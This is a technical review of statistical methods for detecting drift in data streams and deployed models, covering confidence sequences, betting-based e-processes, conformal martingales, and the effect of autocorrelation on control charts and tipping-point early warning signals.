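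With unlimited looks, the interval is certain to miss the mean at some point. Consider only the looks after 100 readings, 10,000 readings, 1,000,000 readings and so on. At each look after the first, 99% of the data are new, so the standardised error of the average has a correlation of only 0.1 with its value at the previous look. Each look therefore gives the interval a nearly independent 5% chance of missing the mean, and in an endless series of such chances a miss must eventually occur. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest standardised errors grow like √(2 log log *t*), which slowly passes any fixed limit, including 1.96. This is why the formula for the confidence sequence contains a log log term. The statistician Francis Anscombe called testing until a result is significant "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

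A confidence sequence remains valid under any stopping rule, or none. Howard and colleagues prove that its guarantee holds even at a time chosen in hindsight. A confidence sequence also provides a simple test for drift. If the mean is constant, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain it and therefore overlap. An interval that lies entirely outside an earlier one is evidence that the mean has moved.

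The method does not require independent readings or a constant mean. Without them, it estimates the average of each reading's expected value given all earlier readings. In an autocorrelated stream, a high reading raises the expected value of the next one, so this average can differ from the long-run mean that the operator cares about.

The interval's width also depends on what the operator can assume about the spread of the outcomes. Howard and colleagues simulated streams of 100,000 yes-or-no outcomes with a 1% chance of "yes", much like the errors of a good service. Intervals that used only the range from 0 to 1 were far too wide. Intervals that plugged in the estimated variance were so narrow that they excluded the true rate too often. Correcting for the error in that estimate made the intervals only slightly wider and kept their error rate within the bound.

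### Evidence as a bet

Ramdas and colleagues explain anytime-valid methods through gambling. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. Before each reading, the gambler chooses a payoff per unit staked for every possible outcome. No payoff can be negative, and if nothing is wrong, the expected payoff given everything seen so far can be at most 1. The gambler stakes all the money each time, so the wealth after *n* readings is the product of the *n* payoffs.

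For example, suppose the hypothesis is that each request to a service fails with a probability of at most 1%, and the operator worries about a rise to 3%. The bet can multiply the money by 3 after a failure and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, after a success. At a failure rate of 1%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. At 3%, the money grows by about 1.3% per request in the long run and takes about 230 requests to reach 20 units.

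Such wealth is an e-process, meaning accumulated evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if nothing is wrong. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, turns it into an alarm rule:

P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 1/α, which happens with some probability *q*. The expected wealth at stopping is at least *q*/α but can't exceed 1, so *q* is at most α. With α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20 no matter how long monitoring continues. Wald's bound of e^(−*a*) for a sum of log-likelihood ratios is a special case, because a likelihood ratio is a fair bet. Ramdas and colleagues note that it is also the bet with the fastest long-run growth when both distributions are known.

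An operator who doesn't know whether the failure rate might rise to 2% or 10% can split the starting money between bets designed for several rates, and the total is still an e-process. To build a confidence sequence the same way, the operator runs one bet against each candidate value of the mean. The interval contains every candidate for which the evidence against it has not yet reached 1/α.

The proof requires each bet to be fair given the past, but it does not require independent readings. Bets can be unfair even when the long-run failure rate is exactly 1%. If failures come in bursts, the chance of a failure just after another one may be far above 1%. The bet then favours the bettor during every burst, and the bound no longer holds.

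### Conformal test martingales

The bet on failures needs a stated failure rate, but often an operator only wants to know whether new data resemble the old, whatever the distribution. This amounts to testing exchangeability. A gambler who uses every detail of the readings can't make money against this hypothesis in a single game. Ramdas and colleagues describe two solutions. One is to play a separate game against each distribution the hypothesis allows and count only the smallest wealth. The other is to discard information and bet on ranks alone, which gives a conformal test martingale.

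The construction starts with a score *s* for each reading, such as the model's prediction error. The conformal p-value of the newest score is its rank among all *n* scores so far, as a fraction:

*p*ₙ = (number of scores above *s*ₙ + *U* × number of scores equal to *s*ₙ) / *n*.

*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and *s*ₙ counts as equal to itself. If the readings are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to take each of the *n* ranks, so *p*ₙ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Successive p-values are also independent. Both facts hold for any distribution of the scores.

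A common bet multiplies the evidence by ε*p*^(ε−1), for a constant ε between 0 and 1. This multiplier averages 1 over *p* from 0 to 1, so the bet is fair. With ε = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5/√*p*, which increases the evidence whenever *p* is below 0.25.

| p-value | Multiplier | Evidence after one such reading | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
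| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Two consecutive p-values of 0.01 raise the evidence from 1 to 25, above the alarm threshold of 20 for α = 0.05. If a p-value of 0.5 comes first, the evidence reaches only 17.7 after the same two readings, still below the threshold.

The false alarm bound holds for any fixed score, but the delay depends heavily on the score the operator picks. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then fed them 1,000 more white wines followed by red ones. They used a different bet and an alarm threshold of 100, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%. The median delay was 55 red wines when the score was the signed prediction error of a small neural network, 88 with the network's absolute error, and 720 with the absolute error of a support vector regression model. It was 29 with a score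 that measured only the distance between a wine's chemistry and the nearest training example. That score can also raise an alarm when the inputs change but the model's predictions are no worse.

### Why late changes are hard to detect

When nothing is wrong, the evidence has an expected value of 1, but only because rare streams with enormous gains keep the average up. In almost every stream it shrinks towards zero. With ε = 0.5, it typically falls by about 18% per reading. After 100 uneventful readings it is around 4 in a billion, and it would take fourteen p-values of 0.01 to raise it to 20. After 1,000 uneventful readings, it would take 122. Vovk and colleagues simulated their own bet over a million readings without a change, and the median final evidence was 10^(−1720).

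Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid this loss by sending in a new gambler with a new unit of money at every reading. If *L*ₙ is the multiplier at reading *n*, the total wealth is

*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from *M*₀ = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with a bet in place of the likelihood ratio, and the same proof establishes its false alarm guarantee. If nothing has changed, the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of readings, so raising an alarm when the total reaches 1,000 gives an in-control ARL of at least 1,000 readings. In the example with ε = 0.5, five p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough to reach that threshold, no matter how long the monitor has been running.

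Shin and colleagues call any statistic with this property an e-detector. The readings need not be independent or share one distribution, as long as each bet is fair given the past. They applied an e-detector to the points difference in each game of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that its size never exceeds 80 and that its mean before the change is at most −1. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games (more than ten seasons), the e-detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned.

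An e-detector does not bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the wait for one varies widely. Vovk and colleagues ran their conformal Shiryaev–Roberts rule 100,000 times without a change, at a threshold of one million. The mean wait was 1.125 million readings, but a quarter of the runs raised an alarm within 320,000. The chance of an early false alarm is still limited, which an ARL requirement alone would not guarantee. Applying the argument about expected totals to the first *m* readings shows that, for a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm among them is at most *m*/1,000.

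### Restarts that share a single stake

A monitor can also keep restarting and still bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but all the gamblers, including those who have yet to start, must then share one unit of money. Late starters receive little, so they need stronger evidence to raise an alarm, and the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any detector with such a bound, even one that knows the distributions before and after the change. An operator who wants a delay that doesn't depend on the age of the monitor has to accept an ARL guarantee instead.

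*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that older conformal methods can take much longer to detect a change than the best possible delay, which grows with the logarithm of the required ARL. A martingale that never restarts can have a delay proportional to the time of the change. The conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can have a delay proportional to the square root of the required ARL, either because the bet is poorly suited to the change or because earlier readings have shifted the money towards the wrong bets. For an ARL of one million, the square root is 1,000 and the logarithm is about 14.

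Their own method restarts a mixture of bets at every reading and learns a score from the data. For a change after reading *T*, its delay approaches log(*T*)/*D* when it bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and log(ARL)/*D* when it bounds the ARL, where *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second formula is also CUSUM's first-order delay when both distributions are known, so in the long run, not knowing them adds no delay to first order. The result assumes independent readings and a change late enough to leave plenty of earlier data to learn from. In a simulation with a simpler version and a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350.

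### Ranking against a fixed reference set

Ranking each score among all earlier ones has another drawback. After a change, the new scores join the comparison set and soon look normal. In one of the wine experiments, the evidence stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines. An operator can avoid this by ranking every score against a fixed reference set, but then the p-values no longer meet the premise of Ville's inequality. If the reference set contains slightly low scores, new scores will always tend to rank too high, and the bets can accumulate strong evidence of a change when nothing is wrong. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a software package that supports monitoring with a fixed split, and presents its plots of this monitoring only as illustrations, without the guarantee.

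Liu and colleagues build on an earlier correction by Shaer and colleagues, which reduces the payoff of every bet to allow for the largest plausible error in the reference set. A bet therefore gains only when the ranks deviate by more than that error. If α is the allowed chance of a false alarm with a typical reference set and δ is the chance of drawing an atypical one, the total chance of a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75% when both are 5%.

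The allowance for error in the reference sample makes small changes undetectable. With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 5%, the simplest version of this allowance corresponds to a deviation of 0.043 in the average rank, measured from 0 to 1. For normally distributed scores, a shift of less than about 0.15 standard deviations moves the average rank by less than that, so it goes undetected however long it lasts. CUSUM with an exactly known baseline would eventually detect such a shift.

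Liu and colleagues added shared restarts to this method and tested it by monitoring an image classifier's uncertainty when photographs suddenly became blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the change, the new method had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the earlier method's median delay rose from 24 readings for an immediate change to 216 for a change after 4,000 readings. The new method needed only two to four more readings each time the number of readings before the change grew by a factor of 2.7.

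### Monitoring calibration

A model can stay accurate while its stated probabilities become wrong, for instance if it grows overconfident. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called PITMonitor. The method records where each outcome fell in the model's predicted distribution, as a number between 0 and 1. The number is 0.9 if the model gave a 90% probability to a lower outcome. These numbers are spread evenly if the model is perfectly calibrated and cluster near 0 and 1 if it is overconfident.

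PITMonitor tests only whether the pattern changes, so a model that has always been overconfident raises no alarm. This suits an operator who has already accepted the model as it is. The method converts the numbers into conformal p-values and bets that new p-values will fall where earlier ones were common. It also starts a new bet at every reading, dividing one stake among them so that the bet starting at reading τ receives a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)). A bet that starts at reading 1,000 must therefore multiply its share by 20 million to trigger an alarm alone at α = 0.05. The slower-falling shares that Liu and colleagues chose reduce this factor to 1.4 million.

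Farran compared PITMonitor with seven standard drift detectors on a simulated regression task with three kinds of drift. PITMonitor detected about as many changes as the best of them, but took much longer when the drift affected only part of the input space. The false alarm proof assumes that the numbers are independent and identically distributed while calibration is stable.

### Monitoring whether risk exceeds a tolerated level

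The conformal methods react to any change that shows in the score, including improvements. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) instead describes a monitor for increases in risk, meaning the model's average loss, such as its error rate. Before deployment, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the risk from held-out data and chooses a tolerated increase. After deployment, a confidence sequence gives a lower bound on the running risk, the average since launch. The monitor raises an alarm once this lower bound exceeds the earlier upper bound plus the tolerance. If the running risk never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of any alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The method needs true labels for at least a representative sample of the deployed model's outputs.

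glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python library, simulates a similar monitor with a fixed limit. An AI assistant hallucinates in 28% of conversations, and the limit is 30%. Each week brings 100 conversations, all graded by a language model and 20 also by people. Over 50 weeks without drift, a new confidence interval each week produced four false alarms, and the anytime-valid monitor produced none. This was a single simulated stream, and the monitor ran at a confidence level of 70%, which permits a false alarm in up to 30% of such streams.

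In a second simulation, the true rate starts to climb in week 16 and passes 30% in week 18, but the monitor doesn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate is 55%. Much of the delay comes from monitoring the average since launch. Because the good early weeks still count, the true average doesn't pass 30% until week 25 and is only 36% by week 38. A long record of good performance makes such a monitor slower to react, even though its false alarm bound is correct.

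### Allowing for expected changes in the inputs

A deployed model often receives a different mix of inputs from the one in its calibration data, and the operator may expect this. Weighted conformal p-values correct for the difference by weighting each calibration score by how frequent that type of input is in deployment, divided by its frequency in calibration. Suppose the calibration set holds 80 short prompts and 20 long ones, but half of the deployed prompts are long. Short prompts then get a weight of 0.625 and long ones 2.5. If two short and six long calibration prompts have error scores at least as high as that of a new long prompt, its ordinary p-value is (8 + 1)/101, or 0.09. The weighted version is (1.25 + 15 + 2.5)/102.5, or 0.18. With ε = 0.5, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.17 instead of 1.68, so the expected increase in long prompts adds less to the evidence of a problem.

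WATCH, which Prinster and colleagues introduced in 2025, bets on weighted p-values of this kind. It is designed to adapt to mild shifts in the inputs but still raise an alarm if the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes or the inputs shift too far. These weights correct the ranks and are unrelated to the shares of money in a restarted bet.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe when weighting is valid for a single p-value. The calibration set must contain every kind of input that occurs in deployment, since weighting cannot make up for missing examples. What counts as normal for a given input must stay the same, and the weights must be correct. In practice the operator has to estimate the weights, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. An alarm may mean that the model's task has changed or that the weights were wrong.

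### Adaptive conformal intervals

Conformal methods can also produce prediction intervals. The interval contains every value whose conformal p-value would exceed α, and with exchangeable data it misses the next reading with a probability of at most α. Gibbs and Candès proposed a version for changing data in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It adjusts the working error level α*ₜ* after each reading:

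α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − miss*ₜ*),

where miss*ₜ* is 1 if the interval missed the reading and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the level and widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly.

This rule guarantees the long-run share of misses for any data, even data that an adversary chooses. The working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because the interval covers everything when the level is below 0 and nothing when it is above 1. Adding up the updates then shows that over *T* readings, starting from α = 0.05, the share of misses differs from 5% by at most (0.95 + γ)/(γ*T*). With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 readings, the share is between about 4% and 6%.

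Long-run coverage does not guarantee against false alarms. With 95% intervals, an operator who treats each miss as an alarm gets a false alarm on about one reading in twenty, or 72 a day with readings every minute. The misses may also come in clusters, since the bound limits only their total. Even useless intervals can have exactly the right coverage. A method that gives an interval containing every possible value for 19 readings out of 20, and an empty interval for the twentieth, has 95% coverage on any data.

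Most importantly for monitoring, the rule hides lasting changes. Suppose a fault pushes readings outside the interval. With γ = 0.01, six misses in a row take the working level from 0.05 to below zero, and the next interval covers everything. The share of misses soon returns to 5% although the fault remains. A sudden drop in the working level or widening of the intervals may be useful to monitor, but it needs its own threshold and evidence about false alarms.

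### What each method assumes and bounds

| Method | Premise when nothing is wrong | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | Independent readings with one mean, and a single look planned in advance | Chance that this one interval excludes the mean |
| Conformal prediction interval | Exchangeable readings | Chance that the interval misses the next reading |
| Confidence sequence | Limited tails or range, given the past | Chance of ever excluding the average conditional mean |
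| E-process with threshold 1/α | Every bet is fair given the past | Chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| Conformal test martingale | Exchangeable readings and a fixed score | Chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| Taxed bets against a fixed reference set | Independent readings from the same distribution as the reference set | Chance of ever raising a false alarm, including the risk of an untypical reference set |
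| E-detector | Every bet is fair given the past | In-control ARL, from below |
| PITMonitor | Independent, identically distributed positions of outcomes in the predicted distributions | Chance of ever raising an alarm while calibration is stable |
| Risk monitor | Representative labels and a limited range of losses | Chance of ever raising an alarm while the running risk is tolerable |
| WATCH | Correct weights, overlapping inputs and an unchanged relation between inputs and outputs | Chance of ever raising an alarm over the expected input shift |
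| Adaptive conformal interval | None | Long-run share of misses, but not false alarms |

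## How autocorrelation changes the false alarm rate

Most of the guarantees described so far require independent or exchangeable readings, or bets that are fair given the past. Telemetry often meets none of these conditions. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, trace autocorrelation to the sampling rate. Automated logging makes very fast sampling easy, and if readings arrive faster than the system absorbs a disturbance, the same disturbance affects several of them. Autocorrelation makes some alarm rules raise fewer false alarms and others many times more.

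### How much correlated readings are worth

The simplest model of a correlated stream is the first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), process:

*y*ₜ − μ = φ(*y*ₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ.

Each deviation from the mean μ is φ times the previous one plus independent noise ε with variance σ². The coefficient φ lies between −1 and 1 and equals the correlation at lag 1. Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, shows that the variance of the readings is σ²/(1 − φ²) and that readings *k* steps apart have a correlation of φ^*k*. With φ = 0.9, the variance of the readings is 5.3 times that of the noise. The correlation is 0.35 at ten steps and 0.005 at fifty, so a stream that is strongly correlated when logged at every step can be nearly independent when logged at every fiftieth.

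Sums of correlated readings vary more than sums of independent ones, because every pair of readings contributes its covariance. Over a long stretch, the variance per reading in the sum approaches the long-run variance:

ordinary variance × (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + …) = ordinary variance × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

For estimating a mean, *n* correlated readings are therefore worth about *n*(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. With φ = 0.5, 100 readings are worth 33. With φ = 0.9, they are worth about 5. (The exact figure for a sample of 100 is 5.8, because readings near the ends have fewer neighbours.)

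Autocorrelation makes baselines much less reliable than they look. With φ = 0.9, the standard error of a baseline mean from 100 readings is 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.1, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,900 readings. An error of 0.41 would cancel most of the allowance in a CUSUM designed to detect shifts of one standard deviation.

### Charts that check each reading separately

Suppose a Shewhart chart has limits at three standard deviations and the operator knows the true overall standard deviation. Correlation doesn't change the chance that any one reading falls outside the limits, which is still 0.27% for normal data, but it makes those readings come in clusters. With φ = 0.9, a reading above the upper limit is followed by another nearly half the time, compared with about one time in 700 for independent readings. Because the overall rate of exceedances is unchanged, clustering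 leaves longer gaps between clusters, so the first false alarm comes later on average.

Wieringa cites a 1995 proof by Schmid that, for normally distributed stationary streams, correlation never makes the in-control ARL of this chart shorter than it would be with independent readings. *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts* (Mulder, Morris and Martin, 2003) calculates the size of the effect for AR(1) streams and checks it against 10,000 simulated runs per setting. To bring the ARL back down to 370, the limits have to narrow from 3 standard deviations to 2.98 at φ = 0.5 and to 2.71 at φ = 0.9. With independent readings, limits of 2.71 would produce a false alarm every 149 checks on average. The effect is therefore negligible at moderate correlation and large only when φ is close to 1.

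The longer ARL is a doubtful benefit, because an operator who leaves the monitor running after the first alarm gets as many alarms in total as with independent data. Wieringa also found that the chart becomes slower to detect real shifts. Tightening the limits to restore the ARL removed most of this delay at φ = 0.3 and 0.6, but at φ = 0.9 the chart was still considerably slower than one for independent data.

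All this assumes that the limits use the correct overall standard deviation. A common method estimates it from the differences between neighbouring readings, which prevents a slow drift from inflating the estimate. But when neighbouring readings resemble each other, their differences are small and the method underestimates the standard deviation. In an AR(1) stream, the estimate is √(1 − φ) times the true value. With φ = 0.5, limits meant to be 3 standard deviations from the mean are only 2.1 away, and the share of readings outside them rises from 0.27% to about 3.4%. A metric checked every minute would then produce 49 false alarms a day instead of four. With φ = 0.9, about a third of all readings fall outside the limits.

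The difference between the two estimates may explain why some statements about these charts conflict. Prajapati (2013), in *Performance of Conventional X-bar Chart for Autocorrelated Data Using Smaller Sample Sizes*, says that autocorrelation raises the false alarm rate of Shewhart charts, but Schmid's proof implies the opposite for a chart with the correct overall standard deviation.

Shewhart's own work has this problem. His 1931 book, the first on quality control, includes 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of an insulating material. He averaged them in consecutive groups of four and set the limits from the variation within groups. Eight of the 51 averages fell outside the limits, compared with an expected 0.14 if the readings were independent. Wieringa notes that Shewhart didn't account for serial correlation, and reaches different conclusions using charts that do. Correlation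 could put many averages outside the limits without any fault. If the readings followed an AR(1) process with φ = 0.5, roughly 9% of the averages, or about five of the 51, would fall outside.

### Rules that add readings up

A CUSUM depends on sums of readings, so their long-run variance affects it. Prajapati's literature review credits Goldsmith and Whitfield with showing in 1961 that positive autocorrelation raises the false alarm rate of CUSUM charts and negative autocorrelation lowers it. In 1974 Johnson and Bagshaw derived a formula for adjusting the in-control ARL when the readings follow an AR(1) process. *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process* quotes their conclusion that the chart is "not robust" to such departures from its assumptions.

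Later calculations gave similar results. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) derives an approximation for a variant of CUSUM. The ARL falls steadily as positive correlation grows, and the approximation matches simulations well. VanBrackle and Reynolds, in *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997), calculated tables for AR(1) streams with added measurement error. According to Prajapati's summary, positive correlation can shorten the in-control ARL and the delay for small and moderate shifts, while lengthening the delay for large ones. The shorter delay isn't much of an advantage, because a rule that raises more false alarms will also tend to raise alarms sooner after a small shift.

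A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Take a one-sided CUSUM with allowance *k* and threshold *h*, applied to readings with mean 0 and variance 1. Now replace the sum by a continuous random motion that drifts down by *k* per reading, has variance *v* per reading and can't go below zero. The average time for this motion to reach the threshold is

ARL ≈ *v*(e^(2*kh*/*v*) − 2*kh*/*v* − 1) / (2*k*²).

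With *v* = 1, this is Siegmund's formula without the 1.166 it adds to the threshold. For correlated readings, *v* is the long-run variance, (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). With *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 and independent readings, the formula gives an ARL of 285. With φ = 0.5, *v* is 3 and the ARL falls to 16. The drop is steep because *v* divides the exponent, which reduces e⁵ (148) to e^1.67 (5.3).

The approximation is reliable only for the direction and rough size of this fall. For independent readings, the exact ARL is about 930. The approximation gives a lower value because it treats the sum as a continuous motion, which can touch the threshold between readings, while a real sum changes only at each reading.

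The table compares this approximation with the two versions of the Shewhart chart.

| φ | Shewhart limits for an ARL of 370, in true standard deviations | Readings outside three-standard-deviation limits estimated from neighbouring differences | Approximate ARL of the CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 3.00 | 0.06% | 11,600 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.27% | 285 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.44% | 134 |
| 0.3 | 3.00 | 1.2% | 41 |
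| 0.5 | 2.98 | 3.4% | 16 |

By this estimate, a correlation of only 0.1 halves the ARL of the CUSUM. A correlation that small would be hard to see in a plot and makes no practical difference to a Shewhart chart with the correct standard deviation. The CUSUM's sensitivity to small, lasting shifts also makes it sensitive to slow random wandering, which looks like a small shift while it lasts.

An EWMA chart has a shorter memory, so autocorrelation affects it less. With λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the running average is 1.53 times what the usual formula gives. Limits meant to be 2.938 standard deviations from the mean are then only 1.92 standard deviations away, and the share of averages outside them rises from 0.3% to 5.4%. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* calls the EWMA chart's ability to detect shifts "quite robust to data correlation", but that doesn't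 mean the usual limits keep their false alarm rate.

Restarted bets have the same weakness, because the logarithm of the accumulated evidence is also a running sum. If a conformal monitor raises an alarm on a correlated stream, it has correctly detected that the readings aren't exchangeable. But they weren't exchangeable before monitoring began either, so the alarm doesn't show that anything has changed.

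### Correlation created by the monitor

Smoothing makes even independent readings autocorrelated. Wieringa points out that an EWMA of independent readings is an AR(1) process with φ = 1 − λ. A dashboard that smooths such readings with λ = 0.1 therefore displays a curve with φ = 0.9.

Smoothing is not a problem in itself, and Wieringa attributes the efficiency of the EWMA chart to the reduction in noise. Problems arise when a second rule is applied to the smoothed curve as if its points were independent. If a CUSUM were run on that curve after rescaling it to variance 1, the long-run variance of its input would be 19, compared with 1 for independent points.

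Moving averages have a similar effect. If a window holds *m* independent readings and moves one reading at a time, averages *j* steps apart have a correlation of 1 − *j*/*m* while their windows overlap. Summing these correlations gives a long-run variance of *m* times the ordinary variance. The chatbot monitor's ten-minute error rate, computed every minute, has the same lag-1 correlation of 0.9 as the smoothed curve above, but the factor is 10 instead of 19. An operator therefore can't use the lag-1 correlation alone to predict the effect on a CUSUM. Forecasts whose outcomes arrive several steps later can produce the same kind of overlap.

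*Physics-Informed Drift Diagnosis for Laser-Plasma Accelerator Operations* (Labun, Hojbota and colleagues, 2026) measures how overlapping windows can affect an alarm. The alarm is part of a monitor for a particle accelerator driven by laser pulses. A model predicts the beam's properties at each shot, and if the model is right, its errors are uncorrelated. The monitor estimates the lag-1 correlation of the errors in beam energy over 40 shots and compares it with a 95% band from −0.34 to 0.28.

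In a simulation of 20,000 sessions of 400 shots with nothing wrong, a rule that raised an alarm the first time the estimate left the band did so in 85.0% of sessions, even though any single window had about the intended error rate of 5%. A two-part test raised false alarms in 0.01% of sessions. It uses non-overlapping windows, requires three consecutive results outside the band on the same side, and adds a check on the size of the errors. Because the two rules differ in several ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlapping windows.

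The number of checks explains the first rule's failure better than the paper's explanation, which is the heavy correlation between overlapping windows. A session has 10 separate windows of 40 shots and 361 overlapping ones. Ten independent checks at 5% would give a false alarm in 40% of sessions, and 361 would give one in almost every session. The correlation reduced the rate to 85%. Bonferroni's correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks, remains valid under any correlation, contrary to what Larsen and colleagues say, but it makes the limits wider than necessary when the test values are correlated.

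The stricter test is also less sensitive. It needs at least 120 shots to confirm a drift in the correlation, and it raised no alarm in either of the paper's two main example sessions, which were simulated with real disturbances. The beam energy in those sessions fell by 10 and 12 MeV from a reference level of 680 MeV.

### Autocorrelation as an early warning

In ecology and climate science, researchers use rising autocorrelation itself as a warning. A system in a stable state recovers from small disturbances. As outside conditions slowly push it towards a bifurcation, the point where that state disappears or becomes unstable, it recovers more and more slowly, which is called critical slowing down. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) explains that the real part of the system's leading eigenvalue approaches zero from below as this happens.

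Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue (2026), in *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series*, give the standard model:

d*x* = −λ(*x* − *x*ₛ)d*t* + σ d*B*.

Here *x*ₛ is the stable state, λ is the recovery rate (unrelated to the λ of an EWMA), and σ is the strength of the random shocks d*B*. Readings taken at intervals of Δ*t* form an AR(1) process with

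φ = e^(−λΔ*t*),

and their variance is σ²/(2λ). As λ falls towards zero, φ approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

| Recovery rate λ, per reading | Readings until half of a disturbance is gone | Lag-1 correlation | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.99 | 50 |

Autocorrelation and variance both rise because each shock lasts longer. Neighbouring readings then share more shocks, which raises autocorrelation, and each reading contains more old shocks, which raises variance. Both can rise before the mean moves, so they could give earlier warning than a rule that monitors only the mean.

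The usual method estimates the variance and lag-1 correlation in a sliding window and looks for an upward trend. Short windows give poor estimates. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.7 at the 95% level takes about 440 readings in each of two separate windows. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) notes that the data should be roughly stationary within each window, which limits how long a window can be.

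Estimates from overlapping windows share data, so they form a smooth curve that can rise for a long time by chance. Researchers usually measure the trend with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every later value is higher than every earlier one and averages 0 if there is no trend. For 150 independent values, a τ above about 0.09 would be significant at the 5% level. Sørbye and colleagues simulated series of 200 readings with constant autocorrelation and estimated its strength in sliding windows of 50, which gives about 150 estimates per series. The 5% threshold for τ was 0.52. An analyst who used the threshold for independent values would see many false warnings in stable systems.

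### Noise that imitates a warning

Variance and correlation can also rise for reasons unrelated to stability. In the standard model, stronger outside shocks raise the variance without changing λ. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* notes that a single extreme event can also raise the variance, and that it can fall before a real transition if outside noise weakens. The paper therefore recommends checking that variance and autocorrelation show similar trends.

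Long-memory noise is harder to deal with because its correlations shrink only as a power of the distance between readings, whereas in an AR(1) process they shrink exponentially. A common model has a single parameter, the Hurst exponent *H*, which is 0.5 for independent readings and higher for longer memory. With *H* = 0.8, the correlation is 0.52 at lag 1 and still 0.08 at lag 100, where an AR(1) process with the same lag-1 correlation would have practically none.

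The long-run variance of such noise is infinite, and collecting more data helps little. With *H* = 0.8, the variance of an average of *n* readings is *n*^(−0.4) times that of a single reading, so 10,000 readings estimate the mean only as well as about 40 independent ones. For an AR(1) process with the same lag-1 correlation, the equivalent is about 3,200. A stable stream with long memory can wander in one direction for a long time, which can look like slowing recovery. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) recommends detrended fluctuation analysis to reduce false positives from slow drifts. This method measures how fluctuations around local trends grow with the length of the window.

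Sørbye and colleagues built a model in which the Hurst exponent changes over time, and used it to reanalyse Greenland ice-core records from before 17 abrupt warmings in the last ice age, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Two earlier studies, which assumed short memory, had found significant increases in lag-1 correlation before five of these events. Sørbye and colleagues found none with the new model, because no event reached the required probability of 95%.

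Long memory was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The earlier models forced variance and correlation to rise together, so an increase in variance alone could look like an increase in correlation. When Sørbye and colleagues let variance change independently of correlation in one of these short-memory models, the significant results disappeared too, except one that they consider spurious, from a series of only 70 readings.

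Their own method misses many real increases. In simulations with randomly chosen start and end values for *H*, it detected 29% of increases in series of 200 readings and 67% in series of 1,000. It raised a false alarm in less than 1% of the series without an increase, but the correlation was falling in most of these series, which makes false alarms easier to avoid than in a stable stream.

The choice of monitored statistic also matters. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses a system with both a position and a velocity. Near the tipping point, the lag-1 correlation of the velocity settles at a value that depends on friction and does not show that the system is slowing down. If friction is strong, the lag-1 correlation of the position is close to 1 from the start, so it has little room to rise visibly.

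### Mixed results, and no clear test on neural networks

*Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (Dylewsky, 2022) describes the record of these indicators on real ecological and climate data as mixed. Abrupt shifts that don't come from a bifurcation may give no warning, for example when a rare extreme event pushes a healthy system out of its normal state. Dylewsky trained a neural network to recognise an approaching transition in simulated magnets, then tested it on abrupt shifts in four climate models. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, ranged from below 0.5 to 0.9.

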